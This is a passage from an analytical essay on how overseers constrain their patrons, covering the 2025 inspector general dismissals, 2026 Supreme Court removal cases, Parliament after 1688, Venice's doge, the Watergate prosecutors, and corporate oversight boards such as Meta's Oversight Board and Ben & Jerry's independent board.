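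On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Most reports put the number dismissed at 17. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a policy institute that condemned the dismissals, counts 15 of the 25 then serving whom a president had appointed and the Senate had confirmed.

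The dismissals came too early, and covered too many people, to be a response to any one investigation. The White House later called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", which differed from the earlier reason of changing priorities but was still not specific to any of them. Trump may have wanted to prevent unwelcome findings. He may also have wanted his own appointees, as Ronald Reagan did in 1981 when he dismissed the inspectors general he had inherited and then reappointed some of them. Following the 2022 rule would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because it required a reason for dismissing each person.

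Congress did little to enforce its own rule. CBS News reported that the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for the notice and reasons Congress was supposed to receive, and that the judge who heard the inspectors general's lawsuit noted he had not replied. By May 2025 Trump had nominated successors for four of the eight inspectors general who sued, and by late September the Senate had confirmed one of those nominees.

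The remaining check was the court, where Judge Ana Reyes said at a hearing in March 2025 that she was uncomfortable with letting Trump break the law without consequence. But in September she refused to reinstate the inspectors general, whom he could lawfully have dismissed again after giving 30 days' notice. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", Government Executive reported, and postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss other officials.

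By 20 July 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled, and Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial. The inspectors general had still received nothing. If they win only pay for the 30 days' notice they didn't get, breaking the rule will have cost the government about a month's salary for each of them.

### What the Supreme Court left protected

Some officials have stronger protection than a notice requirement, because by law the president may remove them only "for cause", meaning for a good reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission and upheld it for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The table compares both cases with that of the inspectors general.

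| Official | Limit on removal | Trump's stated reason | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight inspectors general | Notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | Changing priorities | Out of office, claim for money undecided |
| Rebecca Slaughter, Federal Trade Commission | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Conflict with his administration's priorities | Out of office, limit struck down |
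| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | Only for cause | Alleged mortgage fraud | In office while her lawsuit continues |

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect federal trade commissioners from dismissal by the president. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf, and that voters couldn't otherwise hold him responsible for what the government does. The majority also doubted that protected agencies are independent, arguing that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. An overseer who depends less on one patron may come to depend more on another, although Congress's inability to protect the inspectors general suggests that it is not always a very powerful patron.

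The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but similar protections against dismissal at dozens of other agencies now look vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court left open whether Congress can still protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and did not directly address lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. The three dissenting justices predicted chaos as lower courts tried to work out the ruling's limits.

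Lower courts have since considered whether the president's constitutional power also lets him dismiss ordinary civil servants without following civil service law. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument that it does in October 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). An oversight body's staff may therefore keep more job protection than its leader.

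Inspectors general never had for-cause protection, so *Slaughter* doesn't directly weaken their position, but it does make it harder for Congress to give them stronger protection. Their defenders could argue that an internal auditor differs from an agency that regulates private companies, since the court's examples of executive power included making binding rules and suing companies. But inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and Judge Reyes treated the president's right to remove them as undisputed. Even the notice rule may be in danger, because the government argues that it too limits the president unconstitutionally.

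Cook's case shows that a stronger protection can keep an official in office. In August 2025 a housing official publicly accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. Trump demanded her resignation and tried to dismiss her within days. She was the first Federal Reserve governor a president had tried to dismiss in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order keeping her in office. It held that before making a final decision, the president had to give her an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so.

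The majority also held that courts can review whether a president really has cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. If any past mistake were enough, the majority reasoned, a governor would know that the president could always find a pretext to remove her. This would weigh on her when she voted, so the overseer would be restrained in advance instead of the patron.

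Trump had also skipped a required step when he dismissed the inspectors general, but they lost their jobs and Cook kept hers. The main difference is that Cook's answer to the charges might show that the president had no cause to dismiss her, and he could not dismiss her without cause. He needed no particular reason to dismiss an inspector general, so notice to Congress could save one only if he changed his mind. A procedure protects an overseer much better when someone other than the patron can decide the outcome.

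The court justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing to a long American tradition of independent central banks. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1781 it handed control of new money to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. This illustrates the theory of credible commitment, since Congress gave up a power in order to borrow. Few other overseers have such a history. Even Cook's position is not fully secure. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that the court did not define exactly what counts as cause, and The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* reported that Trump promised "appropriate action" after the ruling.

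Congress could try to protect agencies without limiting the president's power to remove their members. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or requiring support from at least one member of the minority party. If a president dismissed the minority members, the commission could not act. That would deter a president who wants to use the commission's powers, but it would protect a watchdog poorly, because a president could stop an investigation by dismissing those members. Congress could also take powers back from the agencies, but Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto the attempt, so it might need two-thirds of both houses.

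### Delay, publication and resignation

An adviser who can't forbid a decision can still try to delay it, tell the public about it or resign over it. Delay helps most when something else may soon change the patron's mind. The General Advisory Committee gained three months, but in that time there was no treaty and no evidence that the Soviets would hold back, and Congress and the military pushed increasingly hard to build the bomb.

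Public criticism had more effect in the case of the supersonic plane. Congress blocked the plane against Nixon's wishes, which meets the definition of a constraint, but Garwin was one critic among many. Environmental groups objected to the noise, and economists to the cost. The government released Garwin's panel report only in August 1971, after a lawsuit and months after the vote, so only his testimony could have influenced Congress. He could testify because he had a job outside government and knew enough public facts to make his case. The hydrogen bomb's opponents also had outside jobs, but the facts they needed were secret.

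None of these advisers used resignation to much effect. Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant considered resigning after Truman's decision, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson reportedly urged them to stay and keep quiet. This suggests that a public resignation would have embarrassed the government, but the bomb had strong support in Congress, and secrecy would have limited what they could say. Resigning also gives an adviser no leverage over a patron who wants the adviser gone. Nixon ended his science committee partly by accepting resignations that its members had offered as a formality after the 1972 election. The officials who resigned in October 1973 over his order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor had a far larger effect.

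These cases can't show how often candour leads to dismissal, because they are famous partly for ending in dismissal or abolition. Suppose 40 of a ruler's 100 advisers give him unwelcome advice, and he dismisses four of them and one of the 60 who stay quiet. Candour raises the risk of dismissal from under 2% to 10%, but 36 of the 40 candid advisers keep their jobs. A historian who studied only the five dismissals would find that four of the advisers had been candid, but could not work out either risk and might greatly overestimate the danger of candour.

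Quiet successes are missing too, because they rarely leave a record. Four of the five cases are American, and the US government has unusually open archives and courts. Advisers to more secretive rulers may have achieved less or left fewer records of what they achieved.

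## Historical cases of bodies whose patrons could not afford to defy them

Nixon closed his science committee and Trump dismissed the inspectors general, and neither suffered much for it. Other patrons faced severe consequences for defying an overseer, or gave way because they expected to. Three well-known examples of such overseers are the English Parliament after 1688, the councils around the doge of Venice, and the prosecutor who investigated Nixon over Watergate. Asking who would have punished the patron, and how, helps explain why these overseers did better.

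### What the English Parliament gained in 1688

For most of the seventeenth century, English kings summoned Parliament when they wanted taxes and sent it home when it objected to their plans. They also borrowed on terms they then ignored. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the money, and made the lenders renew the loan every year. The lenders got their money back in 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes several of these "forced loans" and notes that kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

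In 1688 James II's opponents drove him from the throne and gave it to William of Orange and his wife Mary. North and Weingast argue that the new arrangements stopped the king from breaking a bargain on his own. He needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could refuse to pay for his projects and, for the first time, could audit his spending. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament voted him enough money to fight a major war against France.

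The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (under 3% of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40%). The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Borrowers usually have to pay higher rates to borrow much more, so North and Weingast take the falling rates and rising debt together as a sign that lenders had come to trust the government.

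In 1694, a group of the government's lenders founded the Bank of England, which gave them more power over the government. The government's loans passed through the Bank, so if the government stopped paying interest on an old loan, it would have trouble getting the money from a new one. The Bank also couldn't lend to the king without Parliament's consent.

### Why William could not do without Parliament

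North and Weingast argue that later monarchs complied with Parliament partly out of fear, because its supporters had removed two kings within 40 years and beheaded the first. The political scientist Gary Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, doubts that this threat had much effect, because deposing a king is dangerous and far too drastic a response to most disputes. He thinks Parliament constrained monarchs mainly by putting expiry dates on its grants of money.

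James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. To compare the two kings, Cox calculated how much of a king's income Parliament could threaten, counting a distant threat for less than a near one:

threatened share = T / [(P + T) × (1 + r)ⁿ]

Here T is the yearly income that Parliament could end in n years, P is the king's permanent income, and r is the rate at which he discounts the future, which Cox set at 10%. Suppose a king has £1 million a year for life and another £1 million a year that Parliament must renew. The threatened share is 45% if the renewal is due in one year and 23% if it is due in eight. Cox put the share at 7% for James II and 69% for William and Mary.

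James could therefore afford to govern without Parliament. If William had tried, he would have lost most of his income within about a year, in the middle of a war. In the compliance condition, the expiry dates raised R, the cost of getting rid of the overseer.

Withholding money was also risky for Parliament, since an unpaid army might lose the war. Cox argues that this made the threat less believable, and that Parliament gradually found a less risky one, which was to hold ministers responsible for the king's acts and refuse money until he removed them. The king could replace a minister without losing a war, so Parliament could make this demand more often.

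William gave way on things he cared about, which is better evidence of constraint than the loans are. He refused to give Parliament control over new public debt until 1693, when he badly needed money and one of his customs grants was about to expire. After the war ended in 1697, the House of Commons cut his army in England to 7,000 men and made him send home his Dutch guards. He was angry enough to draft a speech announcing that he would leave the country, but he gave in.

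### Were the lenders trusting the constitution or a party?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, question the evidence from interest rates. They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, so something other than the English constitution must explain part of the fall in rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms in the short run.

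Gary Cox replies that the interest rate is a poor measure of trust. Charging an unreliable king 30% gives him even more reason not to pay, so it is safer to lend him less money for a shorter time. Before the revolution, nobody willingly made the Crown a long-term loan. Long-term debt of the modern kind was zero until 1693 and reached £29.6 million by 1715. Cox makes a good case that the government became able to borrow, but he accepts that it took a generation to borrow as cheaply as its strongest rivals.

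Another objection is that many members of Parliament would have gained from a default, because most were landowners and taxes on land helped to repay the debt. Financiers made up only 10% to 15% of the House of Commons. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that they were safe from default because they belonged to a wider coalition, the Whig party. Whig landowners voted to repay the lenders, and the lenders supported them on religion, foreign policy and who should inherit the throne.

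The rival Tory party disliked both the debt and the land tax. When it took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons in 1710, Bank of England shares fell 20% in about four months, and the government had to pay more to borrow. Parliament had the same powers as before. The country had been at war since 1702, so the war alone doesn't easily explain the change.

In a later article, *Partisan politics and public debt*, Stasavage (2007) finds that the government's credibility depended more immediately on which party was in power than on institutions, and that it became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of dominance. He allows that the constitutional change may have started the process. In his book on the subject, he gives the Whig party about as much credit as the constitution for the government's improved access to finance.

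France shows what a powerful assembly might have done without such a coalition. After Louis XIV's death in 1715, the duc de Saint-Simon advised the Regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. He expected it to choose default over new taxes, because few of the Crown's lenders would have seats. The Regent could then have escaped the debt without taking the blame. France soon tried a national bank instead, but the Regent could close it whenever he liked. Its founder, John Law, issued far too many banknotes. Stasavage attributes this partly to Law's need to please the Regent.

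Lenders in England were safe because members of Parliament had their own reasons to protect them. People without such allies gained less from Parliament's victory. Only a small minority of adults could vote, and by 1716 Parliament was strong enough to reduce its accountability even to them. That year its Whig majority extended the maximum life of a parliament from three years to seven, including the one then sitting.

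### The doge's oath

Venice went further, both in limiting its ruler and in narrowing the group that limited him. The doge, its head of state, held office for life, and early doges often made their sons co-rulers, which kept the office in the family. *International Trade and Institutional Change*, by Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler (2014), attributes the end of this practice to growing trade with the eastern Mediterranean, which enriched a broad group of merchants who used their wealth to demand limits on the doge. They ended the near-hereditary succession in 1032. In 1172, a Venetian stabbed the doge Vitale II Michiel to death after he came home from a disastrous expedition against the Byzantine Empire, and later that year the merchants established a parliament, the Great Council.

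Part of the explanation is a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed home funded a voyage, and a travelling merchant did the trading for a share of the profit, often a quarter. A young man with no capital could become rich after a few successful voyages. New families therefore kept joining the wealthy, and the doge could neither choose them nor easily govern without their ships and money.

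Each new doge swore an oath, the *promissione*, which listed what he could and couldn't do. It eventually forbade him, for example, to open letters from foreign rulers without his councillors. From 1229, whenever a doge died, a committee of five revised the oath before the next election. A second committee investigated the dead doge's conduct and could make his heirs pay for his abuses.

The committee had an advantage because it worked during a vacancy, when there was no doge to resist and anyone who wanted the office had to accept the new terms. A sitting doge might have fought a restriction that a candidate would swear to without complaint. A Venetian noble was easiest to bind before he took office, just as a prince is more willing to accept limits while he still needs a loan.

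Six councillors, one from each district of Venice, had to approve most of what the doge did. From 1268 the Venetians chose him through a long series of lotteries and votes that ended with 41 electors, which made it hard for any family to know whom to bribe. In 1310 they added the Council of Ten to deal with conspiracies. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted in 1355 to overthrow the nobles and rule alone, the Council had him beheaded within days of discovering the plot. A century later the Council forced the elderly Doge Francesco Foscari to abdicate.

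The other leading families would therefore be the ones to punish a disobedient doge. They commanded the ships, lent the state money and sat on the councils, and the doge had no force of his own that could defeat them.

### How a few families captured the councils

The Great Council's power made its seats valuable. Puga and Trefler argue that from 1297 a small group of especially rich merchants shut their competitors out. A reform that year, known as the *Serrata* or closure, favoured men who had recently sat in the council and made it harder for others to enter. Membership became hereditary within about three decades. The same families then restricted access to the most profitable long-distance trade, which the state ran in convoys of galleys.

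Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 members of the council and compared their families' use of the *colleganza* just before and after 1297. They also studied 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599, and found that leading families used marriage alliances to monopolise the galley trade. Families that had been powerful before 1297 clearly gained the most, while inequality grew and fewer outsiders could rise.

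The historian Frederic Lane emphasised a more favourable side of the reform. The council at first grew much larger, which brought rival families inside and gave them less reason to fight for power in the streets. Both accounts may be right, since members could share power peacefully with one another while keeping everybody else out.

The councils kept the doge under tight control until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797, five centuries after a narrow group had captured them. This fits Myerson's warning that a strong court may protect only its own members. Poor merchants who had once gained from the limits on the doge might have gained nothing from them by 1400, because the men who restrained the doge also kept poor merchants out of the galley trade.

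### The prosecutor Nixon dismissed

In June 1972 burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. The following spring Nixon needed the Senate to confirm a new attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and senators insisted that he appoint an independent prosecutor. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and issued a regulation that protected Cox from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties". But Cox still worked in the Justice Department, under the president he was investigating.

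In July 1973 a former White House aide revealed that Nixon had been secretly recording his conversations. Cox demanded some of the tapes, and two courts supported him. Nixon instead offered written summaries, which a senator would check against the tapes. He also ordered Cox to stop asking for more. Cox refused. On Saturday 20 October, Nixon told Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order.

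The regulation protecting Cox did not prevent his dismissal, just as the notice rule did not prevent the dismissal of inspectors general in 2025. A federal judge ruled in November 1973 that dismissing Cox had violated the regulation, but he did not return to the job.

Outside the courts, by contrast, the dismissal drew hundreds of thousands of telegrams to Washington. Members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon, and the House Judiciary Committee began preparing an inquiry. Three days after the dismissal, Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes he had dismissed Cox to keep. By early November, Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, was the new special prosecutor.

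Jaworski had stronger terms. Nixon promised not to dismiss him or limit his independence without consulting eight congressional leaders from both parties and finding a consensus among them. This protection was still only a regulation, which the administration could in principle have revoked. But Nixon would have had to start by discussing the dismissal with people who could help impeach him.

In April 1974 Jaworski demanded recordings of 64 more conversations. Nixon's lawyers argued that this was a dispute within the executive branch, which courts had no authority to settle. In July the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against him in *United States v. Nixon*. It reasoned that the attorney general could have revoked the regulation that gave Jaworski his authority but hadn't, and that the executive branch had to obey the regulation while it was in force. Nixon handed over the tapes. One of them showed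 that he had approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. His remaining support in Congress collapsed, and he resigned on 9 August.

A rule that Nixon's own administration had issued therefore bound him for nine months, because revoking it would have done him too much damage. He had misjudged that damage in October 1973, when he defied his overseer. The case is unusually informative because observers could see the consequences of defiance, which they can only guess at when a patron obeys.

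A stronger president might have suffered less political damage for dismissing Cox. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, Nixon's popularity had already fallen sharply, and his vice-president had resigned ten days earlier over a separate corruption case. Voters also did not need to understand executive privilege to see that Nixon had dismissed the man investigating him in order to withhold evidence.

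### A law that made prosecutors too independent

Congress didn't want the next investigation to depend on such luck, so in the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 it created what was later called the independent counsel. If the attorney general found sufficient grounds to investigate a senior official, a panel of three judges, rather than the executive branch, chose the prosecutor, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for cause.

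The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, objecting that nobody was accountable for what an independent counsel did. If an ordinary federal prosecutor abuses her power, voters can blame the president who appointed her, but they had nobody to blame for an independent counsel. An ordinary prosecutor also has many cases and a limited budget, so she drops the weak ones. An independent counsel had one main target and almost no spending limit, and might keep looking until something turned up.

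Two long investigations persuaded many politicians that he was right. Lawrence Walsh angered Republicans by spending more than six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Kenneth Starr took over an inquiry into an Arkansas land deal in 1994, and by 1998 he was investigating whether President Clinton had lied under oath about an affair with a White House intern. The attorney general and the judges had approved this extension. The House impeached Clinton, and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999.

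By then independent counsels had investigated officials from both parties. Starr himself told senators not to renew the law, and Congress let it expire on 30 June 1999. The Justice Department replaced it with regulations under which the attorney general appoints a special counsel and can dismiss the counsel for misconduct or other good cause.

The independent counsel was safer from the president than Cox had been, but still depended on Congress, which had to renew the law every few years. Cox needed public support to survive, which gave him a reason to seem fair and to stick to evidence that people could understand. An independent counsel needed public support less during an investigation, and little of it remained when the law came up for renewal. Some complaints surely came from politicians who simply disliked being investigated, so the law's unpopularity doesn't prove that the prosecutors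 behaved badly.

### Comparison with overseers who were easy to dismiss

The table sets the three cases beside two overseers whose patrons got rid of them at little cost.

| Overseer | What the patron stood to lose | Who could make the patron lose it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Parliament, 1690s | Money for a war | Parliament and lenders | William gave way on debt and the army |
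| Venetian councils | Office, and sometimes life | The other leading families | One doge executed, another forced out |
| Watergate prosecutor | The presidency | Congress, under public pressure | Nixon gave up the tapes and later resigned |
| Office of Technology Assessment | A source of advice | Hardly anyone | Congress stopped its funding |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | Some criticism | Congress, which did little | They lost their jobs |

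The successful overseers had allies with both the power and their own reasons to take away something the patron needed. English lenders wanted their money back, Venetian nobles feared a monarchy, and Nixon's opponents in Congress stood to gain from his fall. Formal protection doesn't explain these results, because Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment and the inspectors general by law, while Cox and Jaworski relied on regulations.

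Those allies must also be willing to act. Congress could have threatened to impeach Trump over the inspectors general, just as it threatened Nixon over Cox. Its powers alone would not have predicted that it would threaten only Nixon. In 2025 Trump's party controlled both houses, and dismissing 17 little-known officials did not produce a scandal as simple as the missing tapes.

The comparison therefore supports the view that an overseer's strength comes largely from other people's willingness to punish defiance. But these three cases are famous for having succeeded, so they can't show how often such overseers succeed. The famous dismissals likewise can't show how often candour is punished. Similar conditions have sometimes failed to produce a constraint. Charles I governed without Parliament for 11 years from 1629, although he needed money and Parliament claimed control over taxes. Florence,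 like Venice, had rich merchants and elected councils, but it still came under the rule of one family, the Medici.

This argument can also easily become circular. If the evidence that William had too much to lose by defiance is that he obeyed, then no case could count against the theory. Gary Cox avoided this by calculating William's potential losses from the terms of the tax grants, without looking at whether he obeyed. No similar calculation exists for the doges, most of whom never tested the councils. Some may have feared Faliero's fate, but others had spent their careers on those councils and may simply have agreed with them.

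## Oversight boards that companies created for themselves

In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and closed it nine days later. No law had required Google to create the council. Companies may set up their own overseers to win public trust in a controversial product, to share the blame for hard decisions, or to reassure the seller of a much-loved brand they are buying. The table compares four such bodies.

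| Overseer | Who chose the members | Who paid | Strongest formal power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI council | Google | Google | Advice | Closed after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Axon | Advice | Most members resigned in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, later mainly the board | A trust funded by Meta | Binding rulings on single posts | Still working, with less money |
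| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Its own independent directors | Unilever, later Magnum | Veto over uses of the brand | Its independent directors had all gone by early 2026 |

### Two boards that could only advise

Google's council had eight members and was due to meet four times in 2019. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Her views on transgender rights and immigration angered many Google employees, and more than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly turned down his seat. Google then ended the council before it met, so nobody knows whether the company would have taken its advice. Employees with no formal role in overseeing Google had made it abandon a plan in little more than a week.

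Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board from 2018 to 2022. The board formally met twice a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off. The board may not have constrained Axon in this case, since Axon also cited the technology's limitations.

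In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. He had not consulted the board about this plan. Within days nine members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

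The pause is better evidence of a constraint than the decision on face recognition, because Axon had just publicly committed to the drones. But many other people were also criticising the plan, so the effect of the resignations can't be separated from that of the general outcry. Members can also resign only once, and when Axon later set up a new advisory council, the people who had voted against the drones were no longer there to object to the next idea.

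### What Meta has to obey

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened its Oversight Board in 2020 after years of criticism over which posts it removed and which it left up. A contract requires Meta to follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but does not have to adopt them.

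A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up as newsworthy. The board overruled Meta that June, and Meta took the video down. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta refused. A suspension would have been riskier for Meta than removing the video, since it could have led to a conflict with a government.

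Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to two of its members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

The board's binding decisions probably do constrain Meta in many cases, because they often overturned a choice Meta had already made. But they directly affect very few posts. Meta said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Even one million removals a day would mean at least 100,000 possible mistakes daily, while the board has issued about 200 rulings in more than five years.

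Recommendations matter more because they can change the rules for everybody, but the 75% figure doesn't show how many of them constrained Meta. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations and the company adopts 75, but it had already planned 50 of those and adopts only the easiest parts of another 15. Then only ten recommendations have substantially changed the company's conduct.

Outside assessments are mixed. In *Meta's Oversight Board: A Review and Critical Assessment* (2022), David Wong and Luciano Floridi credited the board with making Meta's moderation more transparent, achieving some reforms through its recommendations, and being willing to overrule the company. They also found that its jurisdiction was narrow, its impact was limited, and Meta controlled how far a ruling applied to other posts. (Floridi had served on Google's council.) Harsher critics have accused the board of avoiding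 controversial questions and measuring its own success badly.

The board also depends on Meta for information. Meta told the board that a programme called cross-check, which gave prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed, affected only a small number of decisions. The board learned from a 2021 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the programme covered millions of users, and complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

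### When Meta changed the rules

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people, and cut back its automatic enforcement. These decisions affected far more posts than the Oversight Board had ever ruled on, but the board could not veto policies. In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure, but Meta kept them.

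A year later, in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had significantly cut the board's funding and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. The article also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases to the board and had told members it might stop funding it after 2028.

In May the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board going through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The board may have had money left over, so these figures don't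 show its current budget.

The cuts could be a punishment for candour, since the board had criticised Meta's plans to extend user notes to other countries only days before Platformer's report. But Meta had already made this year's cuts by then, and it was trying to save money to build AI infrastructure. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) adds that Meta had spent the past year dismantling much of its moderation system, so the board was one of several things it no longer wanted to pay for. As with Nixon's science committee, the board may have been easy to cut because it had become less useful, whether or not it had annoyed anyone.

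### The dispute at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics, got a stronger board when Unilever, a multinational consumer goods company, bought it in 2000. Unilever agreed to the board to secure the deal. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the board worked. Nine of the 11 seats were for independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance.

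The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board later said in a lawsuit that it had objected because the closure would have devastated the local economy, and that Unilever had given way. If this is accurate, the board constrained Unilever on this decision.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in the West Bank and other territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Avi Zinger, who held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel, also sold it in those territories, and Israeli law did not let him refuse customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's therefore announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel under a different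 arrangement.

More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued. Its contract with Unilever expressly allowed court orders to prevent breaches, but a judge refused to block the transfer, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm.

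The board did win some concessions when it settled the case that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later fixed the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, saying that Unilever was blocking donations and public statements it had agreed to allow. Unilever denied this.

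In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the two directors the parent company had appointed were left.

The former directors challenged the new rules in court. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the company funds, won permission to join the lawsuit after it stopped receiving money (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement. In August a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever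 of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive conduct and of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Magnum had reportedly planned to choose a new independent chair, who would then choose the other directors. This arrangement resembles the co-opted boards that Coles and colleagues studied, though the new directors may well be serious about the mission. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the question was whether the company would still take unpopular stands (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). By late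 October the founders were exploring a plan to move the company into employee ownership, but Magnum said Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, use the dispute to criticise what they call mission guardians, people who can put a company's mission before profit and whom its investors can't freely replace. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much.

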